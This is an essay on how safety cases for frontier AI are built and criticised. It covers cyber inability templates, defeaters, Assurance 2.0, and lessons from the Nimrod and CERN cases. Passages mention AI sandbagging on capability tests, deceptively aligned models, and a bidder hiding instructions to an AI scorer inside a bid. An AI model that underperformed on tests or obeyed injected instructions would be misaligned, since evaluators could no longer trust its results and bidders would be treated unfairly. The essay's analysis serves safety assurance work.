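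The step from C3.1 to C4.1 substitutes exercises for real attacks. Testers can't have a model attack a real water company, so they use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string from a target system. A computer can grade these. The warrant has two main parts. The exercises must be good predictors of real attacks, and the pass mark must separate models that would help an attacker from models that wouldn't.

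To set the pass mark, testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search. Experiments can measure this, though volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. A developer in a hurry to release its model could also pick exercises that the model is bad at, so Goemans and colleagues recommend outside validation.

The explicit wording also lets a reviewer catch a small mismatch by comparing two sentences. C3.1 is meant to rule out raising a non-expert to the apprentice's level. But the suggested example of a suitably specific claim is that the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline", which would be true of a model that exactly equalled the apprentices.

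Testers can run the model automatically, run it with occasional human help, or measure how much better people do when they have access to it. A study of people chatting with the model would miss users who can program and who build an agent around it, which may let them do more than they could by chatting. The developer therefore has to justify its choice of test set-ups as well as report the scores.

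A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues divide the possible failures into two kinds. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have been sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on a test.

The effort testers need to make depends on the attacker in the scenario. For a non-expert with $1,000, limited effort may be enough. For a state, testers should give the model tools and train it on examples of successful attacks until further effort stops producing large gains. A state may still have a private collection of software flaws to train on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin. In 2024 they thought models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but a reviewer should check that premise again for every new model.

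Three of the template's assumptions have no supporting evidence, and all three are claims of completeness: that there are only two kinds of attack, that only the exercises and the pass mark can be wrong with a proxy task, and that there are only two ways to miss a model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues think completeness may be the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases, because the models are opaque and can do so many things. A reviewer can challenge a completeness claim with a single counterexample, such as the published but unused attack, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

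### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York agree that developers should write explicit arguments, but they complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the practice. They note that Clymer and Buhl both justify using safety cases for AI partly by the record of safety cases in older industries. That record doesn't support the AI version if researchers don't carry over the methods behind it. Feakins and colleagues add that none of the AI safety case research they list has undergone formal peer review.

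The York group also objects that these safety cases justify a release after the fact. In its account, a developer finishes a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and then argues that it is safe. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, although its maker also tests it, for example against bird strikes. The corresponding decisions for AI include whether to remove material on weapons from the training data and whether to adopt an architecture that hides the model's reasoning. The group thinks a safety case should record such decisions and the reasons for them, starting before training.

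Feakins and colleagues' most specific objection is that the cyber template gives no argument connecting claim C2.2, that the system poses no unacceptable risk through novel attacks, to the evidence beneath it. That evidence is that the developer monitors for such attacks (E2.1), will revise the safety case if it finds any (E2.2), and can take the system offline in an emergency (E2.3).

As a point about notation, this is weak, since both CAE and GSN permit an author to attach evidence directly to a claim. But the objection is right about this particular claim. All three items concern what the developer would do after an attack appeared, and none of them shows that the risk is acceptable. A version with the missing steps might look like this:

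```
CLAIM C2.2     Novel attacks that use the system will not cause
  |            unacceptable harm.
  |
ARGUMENT       The developer will detect a novel attack and cut off
  |            access before the harm becomes unacceptable.
  |
  +-- SIDE-CLAIM   The harm grows slowly enough to allow this.
  +-- SIDE-CLAIM   The developer is able to cut off every user, and
  |                will do so despite the commercial cost.
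  |
  +-- SUBCLAIM     It will notice the attack.             (E2.1)
  +-- SUBCLAIM     It will reassess the risk.             (E2.2)
  +-- SUBCLAIM     It can take the system offline fast.   (E2.3)
```

Goemans and colleagues considered both side-claims, but recorded their opposites as reasons to doubt C2.2. They warn that harm could spread faster than anyone can respond, that monitoring may not catch misuse of openly released models in time, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They say a full case should explain how the developer deals with these doubts. In the repaired version, a developer that plans to publish the model's weights can see at once that the second side-claim is false, because it can't take back copies others have downloaded.

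Feakins and colleagues offer their own GSN case, whose top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument beneath it covers two hazardous events. The model could have capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears to share its developer's aims but doesn't. For each event, they argue that the developer has controls in place during development, at deployment and afterwards. They also mark where in the diagram the author should attach a statement of confidence.

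One example of the underlying risk assessment concerns weapons knowledge. The developer can't remove every relevant text from the training data, so it trains the model on human ratings to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before answering. A named person then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

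This gives a reviewer a history of what the developer did and why, which the cyber template lacks. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular system is safe. It covers only two of many hazards, which isn't enough to establish the top-level goal, and its evidence comes from published research by various groups, not from one system's records. A reviewer also can't learn from a list of measures how much risk remains. Someone still has to test the finished model to find that out, and the results will need the kind of argument that Goemans and colleagues set out.

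AI researchers had answered some of the criticism before Feakins and colleagues published it. Buhl and colleagues described safety cases that developers revise as their systems change, and the York group acknowledges that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps across a system's life. Goemans and colleagues focus their template on deployment decisions but say that assurance also matters for earlier ones, such as whether to train a model. They also doubt that the methods of older industries transfer well to frontier AI.

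Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for that doubt in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, so they have little choice but to rely heavily on tests of the finished model.

This reply explains why tests matter so much for AI, but it doesn't justify leaving out the decisions that a developer can control. Those decisions may not matter much for a simple inability argument, because if a model can't help an attacker, it makes little difference why. They matter more for judging the tests, because a reviewer who wants to rule out sandbagging would like to know whether any part of the training rewarded deceptive behaviour, and the final score won't show that. Feakins and colleagues seem right that the history of those decisions belongs in the case, even if it can't replace the tests.

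### What templates add and what they can hide

A template saves authors from inventing each argument from scratch and gives reviewers a list of things to look for. Lee and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research agency CSIRO, propose a more general template than the cyber one. They reviewed 112 studies of AI safety cases and structured arguments and found three recurring faults. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without saying how safe the baseline was or how much worse would be too much. Many didn't say how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring after release.

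Lee and colleagues' template has compulsory entries for the comparison or threshold, the standard that the evidence must meet, and the changes that would require a new assessment. A reviewer can therefore spot an omission without being an expert in the system. They also provide four patterns for recurring problems: capabilities discovered only in testing, the lack of any correct answer to test against, frequent updates, and conflicting thresholds.

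Another York group, which included Feakins's co-author Ibrahim Habli, published *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* in 2025. Its template, BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded), works at a higher level than the other two. The York researchers consider the whole system in the setting where people will use it, weigh safety alongside other ethical concerns, and treat evidence about the AI model as one part of a larger case. A reviewer could use BIG to notice that a cyber case covers the model but not the product a company has built on it. The template would help little in deciding whether capture-the-flag exercises are a good proxy for real attacks, which the cyber template covers in detail.

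An author using any template may reuse an argument without checking that it still works. Lee and colleagues say that a developer can reuse a module by substituting only the claim and the evidence. The argument connecting them then stays the same, and its warrant may too, even though the warrant is the part most likely to depend on the details of a system. For example, a cyber team might reuse the same exercises for a new model and update the scores. If the new model had been trained on those exercises, the case would look complete, but the scores would no longer measure the same ability.

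Lee and colleagues' own case study shows how this can happen. In a government pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. There is no correct score for a bid, so the researchers used their pattern for comparing a new process with an old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency was 3.0% for two human reviewers and 2.8% for a human paired with the AI. They concluded that the new process was at least as consistent as the old one.

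The pattern helps a reviewer find several problems with this argument. The top claim is that the process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as before, but agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right, since an AI that shared its colleague's prejudices would agree with them very often. The researchers also set a tolerance of 5% for a quantity given as −0.2% in one place and 2.8% in another. If the tolerance applies to the difference between the two processes, the new one could reach 8% inconsistency and still pass. If it applies to the inconsistency itself, the new process could reach 5%, which is well above the human figure. Either way, passing the test would not show that the new process is no worse.

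Comparing average consistency is less likely to reveal dangers that the old process never had. A bidder could hide instructions to the AI in the text of a bid, which would not affect a human reviewer. The same model would also read every bid, so a single quirk could disadvantage the same kind of company each time, whereas different human reviewers make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues' pattern calls for adversarial tests, but their case study relies mainly on measures of consistency and agreement. To find these dangers, a reviewer would have to set the template aside and ask how someone might abuse this system.

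## The case for searching for defeaters

A reviewer who asks how a bidder might trick an AI scorer is looking for a *defeater*, which is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them. Some safety engineers think this search should be central to every safety case, because they believe a case becomes credible by surviving organised doubt. They worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they look for evidence that it is safe and tend to find it. The team behind the medical assistant could double its 3,000 test questions and learn almost nothing if they all came from the same textbook. It would learn more by asking why an assistant that passes the test might still harm a patient.

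### Three kinds of defeater

The idea comes from the American philosopher John Pollock, who studied reasoning that is good until new information upsets it. If a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. If the painter then says he painted it white, that is a reason to believe it is not red. Pollock called this a *rebutting* defeater. If instead someone points out that a red lamp is shining on the wall, the wall could still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so. Pollock called this an *undercutting* defeater.

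John Goodenough, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, also uses a third kind. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes an *undermining* defeater as a reason to think the evidence itself is wrong. All three can arise in the drug-dose case:

| Kind | Target | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The assistant told a parent to give a four-year-old an adult dose of paracetamol | Showing that the report is mistaken, or correcting the assistant |
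| Undermining | The evidence | The graders were not pharmacists and passed some unsafe answers | Having pharmacists grade the answers again |
| Undercutting | The inference from evidence to claim | Every test question came from a textbook | Testing with patients' own questions, or narrowing the claim |

If the rebutting defeater is true, the claim is false, however good the test was. The other two leave open whether the assistant is safe. Undercutting defeaters are the easiest to miss, as in the two-box version of the argument. The terms vary between authors. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) applies "undercutting" to any evidence that is too weak for its claim, including a sound test that was too short.

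### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough and his colleagues Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein built a method around defeaters. They noted that engineers had no agreed way to explain how much confidence a safety case deserved. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, proposed that confidence should depend on which reasons for doubt the authors have eliminated. On this view, a test adds confidence only if it removes a reason to think the claim false. This became *eliminative argumentation*, which a team could apply to the medical assistant as follows:

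1. Write down the claim.
2. Ask how it could be false, and write each answer as a sentence beginning with "unless".
3. Under each defeater, put the claims and evidence that would remove it.
4. Ask how each piece of evidence could be wrong, and deal with the answers in the same way.
5. Write down the rule that connects these answers to the claim, and ask when the rule would fail.
6. Continue until every branch ends in something that nobody has a reason to doubt, and mark the doubts that remain.

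Partway through, the drawing might look like this:

```
CLAIM C1          The assistant does not recommend unsafe drug doses.
  |
  +-- DEFEATER R1   Unless it misjudges doses for children.
  |     |
  |   CLAIM C3      It gave no unsafe answer to 600 questions
  |     |           from parents.
  |   EVIDENCE E2   Test report.
  |     |
  |     +-- DEFEATER UM1   Unless the graders missed unsafe doses.
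  |           |
  |         EVIDENCE E3    Second grading by two children's pharmacists.
  |
  +-- DEFEATER R2   Unless it ignores a patient's kidney disease.
  |
  +-- RULE IR1      If R1 and R2 are both false, C1 is true.
        |
        +-- DEFEATER UC1   Unless patients get unsafe doses
                           in some other way.
```

The team has answered R1 but not R2 or UC1. The notation lets an author close off a rule with the words "Is OK" only if the rule is a tautology, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024). IR1 isn't a tautology, since a patient could be pregnant or taking a second drug.

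The software company BlackBerry QNX used this approach for a 2018 safety certification of its operating system. Auditors had already accepted six earlier cases in other notations. The company thought the new case was more honest, and remarked that such honesty may not suit a firm trying to get an inadequate product certified. The company was judging its own work, though, and more detailed evidence comes from a particle accelerator.

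### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, sends two beams of particles around a 27-kilometre ring at nearly the speed of light. A stray beam can badly damage the machine, so a protection system monitors particle losses and should divert the beams into a large graphite block within 400 microseconds of a failure.

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, describes how three engineers from the consultancy Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student wrote an eliminative argument for this system from public documents. They spent two weeks reading, then divided the four subsystems among themselves and built the argument over about seven weeks. They ended the main work once they had broken every branch down far enough to link it to CERN's documents, though the documents left some doubts unsettled. Five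 other engineers reviewed the argument, followed by three senior experts from CERN. The finished case had 506 nodes, of which 105 were defeaters. It took 91.9 working days, a small effort for a protection system that cost roughly $200 million.

One claim was that the absorbers in the beam dump would safely take in stray particles. The defeater was that the beam might be abnormally dense, which the dumping system can't prevent. The team answered it with material from another branch, which explained how other equipment monitors the beam. The team found six such links between branches, all beneath defeaters. It could easily have missed these dependencies if it had argued for each subsystem separately.

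The CERN experts judged 104 of the 105 defeaters relevant. The public documents did not address ten of these doubts in detail. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier paper on the project by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, says that ten defeaters exposed unmitigated risks in the protection system. The later paper's conclusion is weaker, since CERN may have dealt with some of these doubts in records it never published.

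Viger and colleagues calculated that the team found 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%, with no false alarms. The team had listed two of the six it missed but wrongly dismissed them as irrelevant, and it had written three more as claims, so only one was entirely new. But these six are only the misses that the CERN experts noticed. Nobody knows how many defeaters both groups missed, and the CERN experts also co-wrote the paper. The count of false alarms is generous too, because a defeater that CERN had resolved years earlier still counted as relevant.

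Viger and colleagues expect worse results for less mature systems. Their study shows that outsiders can find real gaps in a system's public safety record within a few months, but it did not compare the method with any other, so it doesn't show that outsiders would find fewer gaps with an ordinary hazard analysis.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, also relies on defeaters but centres on a positive argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) refers to the method's positive, negative and residual-risk views. In the positive view, a reviewer asks whether the evidence and reasoning establish the top-level claim. In the negative view, the reviewer examines the doubts raised and the responses to them. The residual view covers the doubts that remain and whether their risk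 is small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss expressing confidence as a probability, which has its own problems.

A case passes when it is *indefeasible*, meaning that its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Certainty isn't necessary. The authors may leave some doubts in place as long as they have examined them and consciously decided to accept them.

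Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of an argument to be deductive wherever possible, with any missing condition written as a side-claim that a reviewer can challenge, so that doubts are easier to find.

Evidence has to pass a separate test. It must be more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false. One measure of this, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is:

```
P(e | c) - P(e | not c)
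-----------------------
P(e | c) + P(e | not c)
```

Suppose an assistant that is safe with patients has a 95% chance of passing the textbook test, and an unsafe one has a 90% chance. The measure is then 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03, so a pass is very weak evidence. If the questions came from patients and an unsafe assistant had only a 20% chance of passing, the measure would be 0.75/1.15, or about 0.65. These percentages are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend "low", "medium" and "high" in place of numbers. The question is useful even without a calculation. In one of their examples, an analyst cites a system having "passed N tests" as evidence of reliability. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the analyst has to change the claim to N successes in a row with no other failures.

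Assurance 2.0 also uses *theories*, which are reusable arguments for a particular method or component. A theory of sound testing might require that the means of judging answers be correct, that the testers follow the procedure, and that the version tested be the version in use. Specialists can examine the theory once, and later authors have to show that their tests meet its conditions. This reduces the danger of reusing an argument without its warrant, because the theory includes the warrant. But a mistake in the theory would affect every case that relies on it. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) would like standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines.

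The most adversarial technique is the *counter-case*, a structured argument that the safety case fails. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving this job to a separate team. The team can start by inverting the original case, attacking its claims and defending the doubts its authors had answered. It needs only one strong defeater to succeed. If it works in complete isolation, however, it may produce objections that have little to do with the system. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how useful counter-cases were. Reviewers have since written counter-cases against a Google DeepMind safety case.

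### Defeating a defeater

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe how their software handles defeaters. It initially treats all the reasoning and evidence in a completed argument as sound. When a reviewer attaches a defeater to part of the argument, the software marks that part as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim.

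In the drug-dose case, a reviewer might attach defeater D1 to side-claim W1, that the test questions resemble the questions patients ask. D1 is that patients will ask about children and no test question does. This leaves C1, the claim that the assistant doesn't recommend unsafe doses, unsupported. The company replies with D2, a defeater of D1, which is that the service blocks questions about children. If the company has good evidence for D2, D1 fails and C1 regains its support. Then a second reviewer finds that the service checks only the account holder's age, so parents can still ask about their children. This defeats D2, so D1 applies again and C1 is unsupported until the company improves the tests or the filter.

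Defeating D1 only restores C1's earlier support, because showing that one objection is mistaken is not evidence that the assistant is safe. The exception is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an *exact* defeater, the direct opposite of the claim it targets. If a team can refute "the assistant recommends unsafe doses", it has shown that the assistant doesn't, and eliminative argumentation depends on refutations of this kind. The second defeater also has to contain a new reason, because merely denying the first does not defeat it.

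If a defeater turns out to be correct, the developer must change the argument, and possibly the system, unless the risk is small enough to accept, in which case the defeater becomes a residual doubt. In a diagram, a residual doubt can look much like an open defeater, since neither needs an argument beneath it. But the software treats a claim as unsupported while it has an open defeater, and no longer counts the defeater against the claim once someone has marked and justified it as a residual risk.

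Suppose a reviewer notices that the assistant might misread a dose in grains, a unit that pharmacists have almost abandoned. Until someone investigates, this is an open defeater. If the company's medical director finds that patients almost never use the unit and that the likely error is harmless, she can record her reasons and accept it as a residual doubt.

A developer under pressure could make a case look complete by relabelling open defeaters as residual, so a reviewer should check who accepted each residual doubt and why. In the CERN case, Millet and colleagues define a residual defeater as one that is unresolved but acceptable, yet they labelled some defeaters residual because they couldn't find an answer in the public documents. Those doubts were still open by the standard of Assurance 2.0.

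Because of the software's starting assumption, a completed case that nobody has challenged gets the same result as one that has survived fifty challenges. A reviewer needs a record of the challenges to tell the two cases apart.

### Keeping the reasons for dismissal

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for that record. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up sixteen criteria for documenting a defeater, which they arranged under the questions what, who, when, where, why and how. A card for D1, had the company dismissed it before launch, might read:

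| Field | Contents | Entry for D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | System version and history of changes | Assistant version 2.1 |
| What | The doubt, and how someone found it | No test question concerns a child; found by comparing the test set with a pharmacy's records |
| Who | The contributors and their expertise | Outside children's pharmacist |
| When | The trigger and the stage of development | Final review before launch |
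| Where | The part of the system and the conditions of use | All answers about doses |
| Why | Severity, likelihood, assumptions, and reasons for pursuing or dismissing the doubt | Severe if it occurs; dismissed because the service accepts only questions about adults |
| How | The response, its limits, remaining risk and triggers for another look | Reopen if the service admits parents, or if over 1% of live questions concern a child |

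A comments field preserves the exchange between the people who raised the doubt and the people who answered it.

The reason for dismissing a defeater should be recorded because it may stop being true. Once the service admits parents, for example, a new safety manager can see from the full entry that D1 applies again, but couldn't tell this from the word "dismissed" alone. An auditor can also challenge a written reason. The CERN team dismissed three defeaters as irrelevant, and the CERN experts overruled the team on two. Three is a tiny sample, but it suggests that reviewers should read the rejected defeaters as well as the accepted ones.

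Gohar and colleagues also worry about developers who game the process. A company could list forty trivial doubts, answer them all, and present the result as a thoroughly tested case. A severity field makes this easier to spot, though the developer may be the one filling it in. Gohar and colleagues have so far tried the cards on two example systems and have not yet studied whether engineers find them useful.

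### Language models as defeater finders

Looking for doubts takes time and imagination, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to language models. Viger and colleagues consider this safer than having a model write the safety case. A model that invents a test result while writing an argument can make an unsafe system look safe, whereas an invented doubt usually just takes an engineer time to dismiss.

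They tested the idea on six safety cases that Critical Systems Labs had written, including the CERN one. Engineers who had the suggested defeaters found them helpful and considered a wider range of doubts. Viger also described this experience to safety certification specialists in a 2025 talk, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*. Other researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to write defeaters for arguments in the eliminative notation. According to Viger and colleagues, other groups have found that models are good at producing defeaters similar to those people had already identified.

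Matching people's defeaters is a modest achievement, since a reviewer mostly needs the doubts that people have missed. The CERN case has also been public since 2023, so a model might recall its defeaters from training. In summarising their experiment, Viger and colleagues don't say how many suggestions the engineers rejected, so it is hard to judge whether the method saves time. If a model suggested 400 doubts, of which twelve were real and new, and an engineer spent ten minutes on each of the 400, sorting them would take about 67 hours. That would be worthwhile for a system that could kill thousands of people, but an engineer who has rejected dozens of bad suggestions may read the later ones less carefully.

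In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest choosing which defeaters to address first by ranking them on how likely they are to prove correct, how much they would damage the argument, and how much effort they would take to resolve. Newer models will probably produce better defeaters than GPT-4 Turbo did. But if a developer uses the same model to write its case and to challenge it, the model may miss the same flaws in both tasks.

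### When to stop looking

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody can know when a list of defeaters is complete. This is a particular problem for Assurance 2.0, which requires that no credible doubt remain, because a team can't examine a doubt that nobody has thought of. Bloomfield and colleagues compare defeaters to the hazards of a physical system and consider a systematic search for them an important topic, but left it to a separate document.

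One reply is to adopt a stopping rule. The CERN team's rule ensured that it followed each line of argument down to documents, but the team could still have missed some lines. Its members also tracked how fast they were adding defeaters, and used this to decide when they understood the system well enough to question the CERN experts. A team could use a similar measure to decide when to end its search. But people also stop finding new defeaters when they are tired or all think alike.

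Independent reviewers help with the second problem. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving people outside the company the explicit goal of finding flaws in the safety case. If two groups work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many defeaters both have missed. Suppose one group finds 40 defeaters and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second group found 60% of the first group's list. If it also found 60% of all the defeaters that exist, there are about 50 in total. The two groups have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the groups search independently, but two teams of AI researchers who have read the same papers do not, so the true number is probably higher.

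Systematic prompts can make a search for defeaters depend less on what people happen to think of. Each of the five CAE blocks suggests standard questions, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies the doubts its researchers found in published safety cases, though they have not yet tested the taxonomy with users. A list drawn from past cases may also omit problems that are new with AI, such as sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues have therefore written a checklist specifically for the cyber inability argument.

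None of these replies proves that a list is complete. When Bloomfield and Rushby aren't sure they have listed every source of doubt, they keep the gap visible by adding one more, labelled "other doubts". Someone then has to decide whether to accept that remaining doubt. For the medical assistant, a company could reasonably accept it if it monitored the answers closely and could correct a mistake after the first few reports. With a model that might help cause a mass-casualty event, the first report could come too late, and the company would have to judge a risk it can't describe.

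## The case against approving systems by safety case

Engineers search for defeaters to correct a bias that comes from arguing for safety. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems, would rather change the task. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who have to show that a system is unsafe collect different evidence from people who have to show that it is safe, and interpret unclear evidence differently. She thought safety engineers contribute most when they try to prove designers wrong, because designers already believe in their design.

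Suppose the medical assistant gives a dose that is ten times too high and corrects itself two sentences later. An engineer who needs support for the claim "no unsafe answers" could mark this answer safe because it ends with the right dose. An engineer trying to show that the assistant is dangerous would ask how many patients stop reading at the first number. Both engineers could be honest and still write very different reports.

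A developer can follow part of Leveson's advice by hiring people to look for defeaters. But the developer usually still decides which defeaters are serious, and does so while trying to finish an argument for release. Critics of safety cases often cite a British military aircraft as an example of how this can go wrong.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct that ran at about 400 degrees. The aircraft's makers had created the danger in stages, by fitting one hot duct in about 1969, adding another in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

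The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. It ended in March 2005 with a large set of documents supporting the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

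Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards, including H73, the fire hazard from the hot ducts, were in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left in this state.

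The two organisations that should have caught this did not read the reports properly. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The Nimrod team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, also signed it off. It then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot duct had ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

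Part of this story fits Leveson's argument. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and he thought this assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. But confirmation bias doesn't explain why an adviser signed for reports it hadn't read. H73 was also already on the list, and a reader could have seen that it was unresolved. The Nimrod team classed it as tolerable without a sound reason, much as a developer might relabel an open defeater as a residual doubt.

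Haddon-Cave, the main investigator of the Nimrod accident, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented it. Nobody can test that judgement, but he did not see the accident as a reason to abandon safety cases. He wanted the ministry to change how it produced them.

### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave described the wider problem as *paper safety*, meaning documents that satisfy a procedure without making anything safer. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen faults he found in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote many of the cases, and the people who flew and maintained it had little say. Writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors paid more attention to whether the writers had followed the process than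 to whether the argument was good. He also called the cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the writers argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe.

He had specific doubts about GSN. An author starts a GSN diagram with the goal that the system is safe, and so risks working backwards from the answer. Some of the diagrams he had seen were yards long. He also cited Tim Kelly, who helped develop GSN at York and warned in 2008 that large, colourful argument diagrams, including CAE ones, can dazzle people. Kelly thought too many projects had someone to write the safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

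Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his Ladbroke Grove inquiry several years earlier. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails and rarely checked what people were actually doing. These faults had therefore appeared in at least two industries, under different regulators, before the Nimrod accident.

Haddon-Cave recommended a single, concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, backed by one register of risks and kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life. He wanted the regulator and the armed services, rather than industry, to draw up these cases, with operators and maintainers playing a major role. Current proposals for frontier AI do nearly the opposite, since the developer writes the safety case. His reasoning would apply more naturally to a hospital or bank that uses a model, because its staff know how people use the system and would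 have to deal with an accident.

### Probative blindness

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), Drew Rae and Rob Alexander called a related problem *probative blindness*. Safety work has this problem if it gives people more confidence than its ability to reveal real danger justifies. In an extreme case, the work would have produced the same reassuring result however dangerous the system was.

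An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 90% chance that an aircraft is safe. She believes that her adviser approves every safe aircraft but only one in ten unsafe ones. When the adviser approves this aircraft, she works out a new probability that it is safe:

```
       0.9 x 1
---------------------  =  0.99 (approximately)
0.9 x 1  +  0.1 x 0.1
```

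But the adviser approves everything without reading it, so an unsafe aircraft was just as likely to pass. The correct calculation is:

```
      0.9 x 1
-------------------  =  0.90
0.9 x 1  +  0.1 x 1
```

The manager now thinks the chance of danger is about one in ninety, but it is still one in ten because the adviser's signature scores zero on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence.

Unlike confirmation bias, this can happen even if everyone involved is neutral. The adviser in the example doesn't need to want the aircraft to pass, so hiring independent reviewers isn't enough to prevent it. If an AI developer gives outside reviewers two days with a model and shows them only the results it has chosen, they may sincerely report finding no problem, but they might have reported the same about a dangerous model. Before relying on any safety activity, a decision-maker should ask what result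 it would have given if the system were unsafe.

### Objections to safety cases for frontier AI

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects" on AI researchers, making them worse at judging how dangerous a model is because their task would be to argue that it is safe. He expects the effect to be worse at AI companies because a company that couldn't make a good case would very likely go ahead anyway, and would press its researchers to make the company look as good as possible.

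Greenblatt wants developers to publish the evidence about risk instead, including safety incidents, broken commitments and dangers that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. He thinks this would be more useful because people disagree so much about the risks of powerful AI. A reader who rejects a company's assumption that its model isn't scheming can do little with a conclusion that depends on that assumption, but could still learn a lot from a record of what the model did. He admits that companies might also play down the risks in these reports.

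The main argument against Greenblatt's view concerns the burden of proof. If a developer has to demonstrate safety, a lack of evidence counts against going ahead. If it only has to report evidence of risk, a lack of evidence can look like good news, and the developer can avoid bad news by not looking for it. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, and that outsiders should object if developers of highly capable models can't meet it. But he predicts that developers will respond by writing bad safety cases, and that criticism of those cases won't be enough to trigger strong action. He also thinks that focusing on safety cases would make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger.

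This objection is mostly a prediction about how companies and governments will behave, so it depends on who can stop a release. An oil company can't operate its platform unless it makes its safety case, which gives it a reason to do better work. Most frontier AI developers don't currently face a reviewer with that power. If they did, Greenblatt's expectation that they would go ahead regardless would be much less plausible, though the effect on researchers' thinking might remain. But a legal requirement isn't enough by itself. Safety cases were compulsory for the Nimrod, but the ministry that accepted the case was also the customer.

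Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could stop testing too early. Feakins and colleagues quote their claim that, under British defence standards from 1997, evaluators "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case". On this reading, a developer could argue that its model is safe either without safeguards or with them, and then "testing can stop". A developer that had shown its model to be harmless without safeguards would have no reason to test them, and so would know little about whether they could contain a more capable successor.

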